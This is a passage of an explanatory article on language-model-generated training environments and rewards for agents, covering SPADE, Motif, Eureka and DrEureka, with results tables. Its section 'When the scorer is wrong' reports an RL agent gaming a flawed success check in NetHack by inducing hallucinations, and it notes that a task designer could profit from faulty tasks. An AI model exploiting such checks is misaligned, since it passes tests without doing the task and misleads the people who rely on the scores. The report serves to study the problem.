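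How much the hints contributed is less clear. Liu and colleagues replaced the whole reward with one that takes less compute, based on how far the agent's success on a task departed from its recent average, and still got about 70% of the gain. They didn't test the 40%-to-60% target without the hints.

For tool use, each environment has simulated tools, a small database and three to five user requests that arrive one at a time. The table gives the 30-billion-parameter model's scores on three tests.

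| Test | Before | After SPADE | AgentScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4, multi-turn | 49.0 | 54.7 | Not reported |
| τ²-bench | 49.0 | 52.6 | 61.8 |
| ACEBench-Agent | 62.0 | 75.9 | 60.0 |

AgentScaler is another system of the same size, whose developers turned thousands of real software interfaces into practice environments. It can be compared only loosely with SPADE, because the two teams trained and tested their systems differently. SPADE did best on the test whose tasks most resemble its own environments. Its team had written the designer's instructions with this family of tests in mind, though they didn't show the designer any test questions. Some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the format.

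### When the scorer is wrong

An agent learns whatever the scorer rewards, including behavior the scorer's author never intended. In Motif's hardest NetHack task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Nobody had made progress on this task without human demonstrations. When trained on the game's reward combined with Llama 2's, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near another monster without attacking until the monster happened to look like the oracle, and the game's software counted this as success.

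The error was in the task's own check, which people had written, and not in Llama 2's reward. Agents trained only on that check never found the trick because they weren't good enough at surviving. Adding Llama 2's reward made the agent capable enough to exploit the error, which had been harmless until then. Klissarov and colleagues also found that when they reworded the prompt to Llama 2, keeping nearly the same meaning, the agent went down and looked for the real oracle. A developer would have trouble predicting either result from reading the prompts.

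Generated tasks contain more ordinary errors too. The instructions for SPADE's designer warn against several:

- A check may already be true at the start. If the agent has to restock monitors to at least five and the shop begins with eight, it gets credit for doing nothing.
- A check may look for the word "laptop" in a list of complete order records, where it can never match, so the agent can't finish.
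- A request may ask for a visit "next week" while the check requires a date that neither the request nor any tool reveals.
- A refund tool may search for an identification number that no other tool ever stores.

SPADE filters these environments in stages. A program first loads each one, starts it and tries a few actions, and rejects it if it crashes. For tool-use tasks, the program also runs every success check on several starting states and rejects the environment if any check raises an error on all of them. A language model then looks for tasks that are impossible, are already complete, or depend on information the agent can't get. The designer has up to five attempts to produce a valid environment.

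The hint reward provides some further protection, because hints for impossible or trivial tasks earn nothing. But it wouldn't catch the oracle problem. If a hint pointed the agent toward a loophole, the gap between the two scores would be large, and the designer would earn more for writing a faulty task.

Eureka avoids much of this by judging every generated reward against a separate score written by people, but that score can have the same problem. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues had a person watch a simulated humanoid run and describe in words what to improve. The resulting runner was slower than the one trained with the best automatic reward, but its gait was steadier, which the original score hadn't measured. Most of the 20 people who later compared videos of the two preferred the steadier runner. Watching an agent is slow, but it can reveal faults that no one thought to write a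 check for.

### From simulation to a real robot

Text can teach a model that ice is slippery, but not how well a particular rubber foot grips a particular floor, or how much force a motor can exert before it shuts down. A simulator supplies values for these properties, but they are partly wrong. Developers usually compensate with domain randomization, varying friction, mass and other settings during training so that the controller learns to cope with a range of conditions. If the range is too narrow, it may not cover real conditions, and if it is too wide, the controller may learn badly. World models that learn from video might eventually supply better values.

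In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4 could choose these ranges. They first ran Eureka with an added instruction to consider safety, such as smooth movement and limits on motor force. They then tested the resulting controller in the simulator, changing one physical setting at a time and recording the values at which it still worked. GPT-4 used these values to choose which settings to vary and by how much. For example, it kept to the lower half of the range for bounciness, on the grounds that the task didn't involve bouncing.

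The team trained controllers for a small four-legged robot this way and tested them on a real five-meter track, with a target speed of 2 meters per second.

| Reward | Physical settings during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Eureka | Fixed | 0 | 0 |
| People's | People's ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4's, with safety | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| GPT-4's, with safety | People's ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
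| GPT-4's, with safety | GPT-4's ranges, without the simulator's limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4's, with safety | Random ranges within the limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4's, with safety | GPT-4's ranges within the limits, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |

The first row shows that a good result in simulation may not carry over to a real robot. Eureka's original rewards had matched or beaten human ones on most simulated tasks, but the controller couldn't walk at all on a real floor. A simulated robot can raise its score by straining its motors in ways a real one can't.

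GPT-4's general knowledge was useful, since its ranges produced much faster robots than random choices within the same limits. Without those limits, GPT-4 had to guess the numbers, and 15 of the 16 controllers moved so violently that the team counted them as failures. Many immediately triggered the robot's power protection. The human reward and ranges came from a project that trained the robot for many speeds, so the comparison at a single speed slightly favors GPT-4.

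In a second, harder test, a robot hand had to rotate a cube for 20 seconds while sensing only the angles of its joints. The average controller trained with GPT-4's settings turned the cube about three quarters of a full turn, compared with half a turn for the human design. But it held on for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the human design never dropped the cube. A small error in the forces at the fingertips can end the attempt, and GPT-4's settings could not correct for it afterwards.

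The same method trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, which the simulator can't model accurately because a real ball squashes and bounces. The robot stayed on for 15.4 seconds on average in the laboratory, attached by a loose strap, and for more than four minutes in some outdoor runs. Ma and colleagues couldn't tell from simulation which of their 16 controllers would work best, so they tried every one on the real robot. Testing them all is practical with a small robot costing under $10,000, but much less so with one that could injure someone when a controller fails.
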